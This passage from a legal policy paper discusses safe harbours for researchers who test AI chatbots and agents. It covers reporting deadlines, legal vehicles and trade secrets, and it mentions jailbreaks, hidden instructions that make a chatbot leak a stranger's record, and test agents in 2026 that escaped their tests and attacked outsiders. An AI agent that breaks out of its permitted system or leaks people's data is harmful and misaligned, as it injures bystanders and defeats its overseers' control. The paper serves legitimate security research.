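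A safe harbour would also need careful rules on deleting data. Portugal requires researchers to keep the data confidential and delete it within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. Requiring immediate deletion could leave an agency unable to tell which applicant to notify, and the researcher unable to show how little she saw. A researcher could reasonably keep one redacted copy and a record of when the incident happened, give both to the operator, and delete her copy once the operator confirms that it has what it needs.

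The researcher should also be required to plan her attack so that it avoids strangers' data where possible. If she could have targeted a consenting colleague's record but chose a stranger's, she should lose her protection even if she later deletes everything.

### Reporting and publication

Belgium sets the clearest deadlines. A researcher must send a brief notice to both the organization and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a potential flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. Portugal requires an immediate report to the system's owner and the Portuguese national cybersecurity centre. Short deadlines suit a leak of personal data, where each day may expose more people, but are poorly suited to a study of bias, which may involve thousands of answers and months of analysis before anyone can tell whether there is a flaw to report.

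The law could therefore require researchers to report a flaw within three days if it exposes data or lets an agent do damage, and before publication otherwise. The report should go first to the operator, which can usually disconnect a leaking database fastest, with a copy to the developer if the model contributed to the flaw. If a company ignores a security report, the researcher could send it to CISA. No federal body has that job for trustworthiness flaws, so Congress would have to assign it, perhaps to CAISI.

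Reports should also include enough detail for the recipient to repeat the test. According to *Policy Pulse*, curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg found that only one of five flaws identified by Anthropic's Mythos model held up on review. Five is a small sample, but it illustrates how unchecked claims can burden maintainers. A researcher who tries and finds nothing should still be protected, without having to file a report.

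Researchers in Belgium lose their legal protection if they publish without the national centre's consent. A similar American rule could let an agency suppress embarrassing findings about its own chatbot. Allowing immediate publication, however, would give criminals a working attack.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025, bars companies that sign its safety chapter from delaying publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would seriously increase a risk. Software researchers often allow 90 days before they publish, which may suit a leak that takes time to repair. But publishing a finding that a chatbot gives worse answers to applicants with foreign names helps no attacker, so the operator has no security reason to ask for three months. It needs a few days to check the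 facts and respond.

### Proof and the claims to bar

If the researcher must prove that she met every condition, a company can sue her and use the cost of the defence to put pressure on her, even if she would win. Latvia's explanatory note goes further, placing responsibility on the researcher and resolving doubts in favour of the organization she tested. But if the accuser must prove bad faith from the start, a thief who keeps quiet about his motives may be hard to convict. The law could split the burden. The researcher would produce her test plan, logs and report, which a careful tester has anyway. The accuser would then have to show that she broke the conditions. A judge should be able to decide this early and make a company that sued without good reason pay her legal fees.

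Which claims a safe harbour bars matters as much as how it defines good faith. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, drafted a defence to the CFAA and estimated that researchers face private lawsuits over "loss" much more often than federal prosecution. Its draft would have blocked suits based only on a loss of more than $5,000, but allowed suits over physical injury or threats to public health or safety. An AI researcher would need a longer list of barred claims, including claims under state hacking laws and Section 1201, and contract claims for testing or publishing.

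She would also need protection from losing her account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accepted a version of this in Europe by signing the EU code. Under the code, a company gives independent evaluators free access to its highest-risk models and promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, for their testing or publications, provided they do not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse people's data or use their findings as threats. The promise covers only evaluators the company selects under its own published criteria, and it does not extend to a benefits chatbot that somebody else has built on the model. But a developer that accepts these terms in Europe would struggle to argue that they are unworkable in the United States.

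### Five legal vehicles

The same clauses would protect a researcher to very different degrees depending on the legal instrument that contained them.

| Vehicle | Whom it would bind | How easily someone could undo it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | A new attorney general could withdraw it at once | Private suits and state charges |
| Defence in the CFAA | Federal prosecutors and anyone suing under the act | Only Congress could repeal it | Contract claims, and state laws unless Congress overrides them |
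| Permanent Section 1201 exception | Copyright owners and federal prosecutors | Only Congress could repeal it | Everything except bypassing technical locks |
| Rule voiding contract terms that forbid research | Developers and operators with such terms | Only Congress could repeal a federal statute | Hacking claims, and account bans unless the rule covers them |
| Condition in federal contracts | Vendors that sell AI to the government | A new administration could drop it from future contracts | AI that the government does not buy |

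A wider **Justice Department policy** would be the quickest to adopt. The Department could replace "security flaw" with a broader phrase and explain how the policy applies to automated testing. *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms* (McLaughlin, 2024) reported that security experts were urging the Department to protect AI testers in April 2024. HackerOne also asked for guidance, but none had come by January 2026, according to Johnson. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the 2022 policy "no substitute for comprehensive CFAA reform" in *DOJ’s New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022).

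In 2013 Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, which would have limited the CFAA mainly to people who get past a technical or physical barrier. It never passed, but *Van Buren* later achieved part of its aim. A researcher who does get past a barrier, as in step (b), still needs a defence like the one in Rapid7's draft, which did not become law either.

Congress would have to specify which offences the defence covers. Latvia's draft grants permission in its cybersecurity law but leaves the criminal code unchanged, relying on an explanatory note that binds neither prosecutors nor courts. *Policy Pulse* reports that Latvian police opened a criminal case against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš in June 2026, a month before the draft appeared, after he publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company. An American safe harbour in an AI statute might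 also fail to help a defendant charged under the CFAA or a state law unless Congress specified that it applied to those charges.

A **permanent Section 1201 exception** would spare researchers the three-year cycle of petitions. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* criticizes two laws affecting security testing for lacking a general or permanent exemption that clearly separates researchers from malicious actors. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, members of Congress were among those who asked the Copyright Office in 2024 to protect AI research. A permanent exception modelled on the Hacking Policy Council's rejected draft would help researchers who must decrypt a hiring program to study its bias, but would add little protection for those typing prompts into a chatbot.

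In a related area, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 already voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop customers from publishing honest reviews, including assessments of a product's performance. A researcher might argue that the Act covers her published findings, but it doesn't protect the jailbreaking that produced them. A new rule could extend this protection to testing. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding a safe harbour for generative AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill about researchers' access to social media data. The bill's 2023 version expired when that Congress ended. Stanford HAI argues that policymakers should mandate safe harbours if companies don't adopt them voluntarily.

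A safe harbour would have to cover account bans as well as lawsuits. If Congress only voided the clause against jailbreaking in a developer's terms of service, the developer could still close a researcher's account without giving a reason. The law would have to forbid retaliation for protected research and give researchers some way to find out why a developer closed their accounts.

The executive branch could introduce a **condition in federal contracts** without a new statute, because it writes most procurement rules. The condition would require AI vendors to authorize good-faith testing of the systems they run for agencies, and to get the same authorization from their suppliers. Because researchers are not parties to the contract, the clause must either give them the right to enforce it or require the vendor to publish the authorization so that they can rely on it.

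Congress has come closest to acting with bills that cover only vulnerability disclosure. The Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act, H.R. 872, would require contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. The House passed it by voice vote, and it was awaiting Senate action in February 2026, according to that month's *Policy Pulse* (2026). In July 2026 the House also passed a weaker version in section 1507 of H.R. 8800, its defence bill for fiscal 2027. That section would direct regulators to require that contractors can receive reports of flaws in the federal systems they operate, but agency heads could waive the requirement for national security or research. The Senate's bill had no such provision, and an almost identical one failed in negotiations over the fiscal 2025 defence act.

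Neither measure would require vendors to permit testing. A contractor could accept a report about its chatbot and then sue the person who sent it. Congress could close this gap by requiring vendors to authorize good-faith research and by defining reportable flaws to include trustworthiness flaws.

### Impostors, bystanders and trade secrets

Critics fear that criminals would call themselves researchers. In a March 2026 debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a British peer opposed an amendment on the Computer Misuse Act because it might allow "people with malevolent intent to get off". The fear has some substance, because an intruder who heard that the police were coming could quickly write a vulnerability report.

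The conditions are the main safeguard against impostors. A thief who claimed to be a researcher would fail them if he sold the data, demanded money or took far more than he needed. The law could also refuse protection to anyone who reported only after learning of an investigation, unless they were still within the reporting deadline. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a British legal defence, wants courts to weigh an act's likely harm and benefit, its proportionality, and the person's intent and competence. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) describes this as a four-pillar framework. A flexible test like this is hard for an impostor to game, but its result is also harder for an honest researcher to predict, so fixed conditions seem better for most cases.

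Industry bodies told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws than Britain, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. These bodies want the law changed, and a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a study would be. Still, if safe harbours regularly let criminals escape prosecution, prosecutors in those countries would have had good reason to say so.

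Bystanders are a harder problem. The applicant whose record appeared in step (b) did not agree to take part, and she gains nothing from a rule that protects the researcher. A safe harbour should leave her free to claim compensation from anyone whose carelessness harmed her. That will often be the contractor that exposed the file, but it could be a researcher who ignored an obvious risk. A hospital or small business that suffered real damage should have the same right. This would make the researcher's legal protection less certain, and she might need insurance from her university. That seems fair, because otherwise strangers would bear the losses her mistakes caused.

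Companies also worry about trade secrets, as the OpenEvidence lawsuits show. A system prompt may contain valuable instructions, which a competitor could extract while claiming to test security. HackerOne's statement treats copying a system to build a competitor as a possible sign of bad faith, and a statute could exclude such copying from protection outright. Federal trade secret law does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, although a contract that forbids it can complicate the argument.

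The law could let a researcher publish that a system prompt leaks, and how often, without printing the prompt. This is harder when the prompt itself is the problem, such as one instructing a benefits chatbot to discourage people from appealing. Federal law already protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but that protection is of little use if the official works for the agency that wrote the prompt. A safe harbour should therefore let researchers publish the passages needed to show harm to the public.

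### When an AI agent does the testing

A researcher may set an AI agent to attack a chatbot overnight and read the results in the morning. The British plan would require accredited researchers to run tests personally, and researchers told The Record that it did not account for AI agents. Sabeen Malik of Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders now need to run automated scanning and agentic red teaming "at machine speed". Requiring a person to type every prompt would rule out most of the serious work on measuring how often a model fails.

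But in the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. That September, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) urged Congress to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. It argued that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the attack on Hugging Face. In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) added that developers had detected most of the incidents only long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly. EFF's recommendations are mostly about companies' own tests, but the same standards could apply to an outside researcher who wants legal protection.

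The researcher should remain responsible for what her agent does, which fits the Ninth Circuit's view that when an AI agent accesses a website, its user is the one accessing it. To qualify for the safe harbour, she would have to use technical controls to confine the agent to the permitted system, keep logs it cannot alter, and have a way to stop it quickly. If the agent escaped despite those precautions, she would still be protected from prosecution but would owe compensation for the damage. If she had relied only on instructions to keep it within the permitted system, she would owe compensation and also lose her protection from prosecution.

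A hobbyist may be unable to afford to meet these conditions for a capable agent, but she could still use a simple script that only sends prompts to one address. Such a script cannot invent a false identity or upload a malicious package, so the law should scale the precautions to what the software can do. Congress should also coordinate this clause with the senators' push, reported by Law360, to make users of advanced models liable for misuse, because a liability law could otherwise punish tests that the safe harbour protects.

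### The benefits chatbot under each vehicle

The table assumes that Congress or the executive branch adopts one vehicle at a time, that its text contains the clauses recommended above, and that the researcher follows them. The contract condition would change her position most, because it gives her permission to use the system, and permission weakens hacking claims under both state and federal law. It would not protect her if she tested a bank's chatbot. For that, she would need a CFAA defence and a rule on contract terms, and Congress would also have to override state hacking laws.

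| Legal position | (a) Jailbreak prompts | (b) Hidden instructions return a stranger's record | (c) Second account after a ban | (d) Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Probably no CFAA violation, but a breach of terms that could cost her the account | Serious risk under federal and state hacking laws, unless the agency's disclosure policy covers the chatbot | Breach of terms, and a CFAA risk if the agency clearly told her to stay away | Generally lawful, but she may lose access or face a contract or trade secret claim |
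| Wider Justice Department policy | No federal charge, even though she seeks trustworthiness flaws | Little change, since the 2022 policy already covers careful security testing | No federal charge if she wins her appeal against the ban | Little change |
| Defence in the CFAA | Removes the remaining doubt under the act; contract claims survive | A defence to federal charges and to suits over investigation costs; state law still applies | A defence if she wins her appeal | Little change, but publishing too early could cost her the defence for (b) |
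| Permanent Section 1201 exception | Little change, since a jailbreak probably bypasses no lock | Helps only if her instructions also break a lock on software | Little change | Little change, unless she releases a tool for breaking locks and the exception covers tools |
| Rule voiding contract terms | No breach of contract, and no ban in retaliation | No contract claim over the test; hacking laws still apply | No contract claim if she wins her appeal; a written order to stay away still creates a CFAA risk | No company could enforce a term that silenced her past the deadline |
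| Condition in federal contracts | The agency, contractor and developer have all authorized the test | Authorized if she planned carefully, stopped at once and reported it | Authorized if she wins her appeal | The vendor could ask for a limited delay but could not forbid publication |
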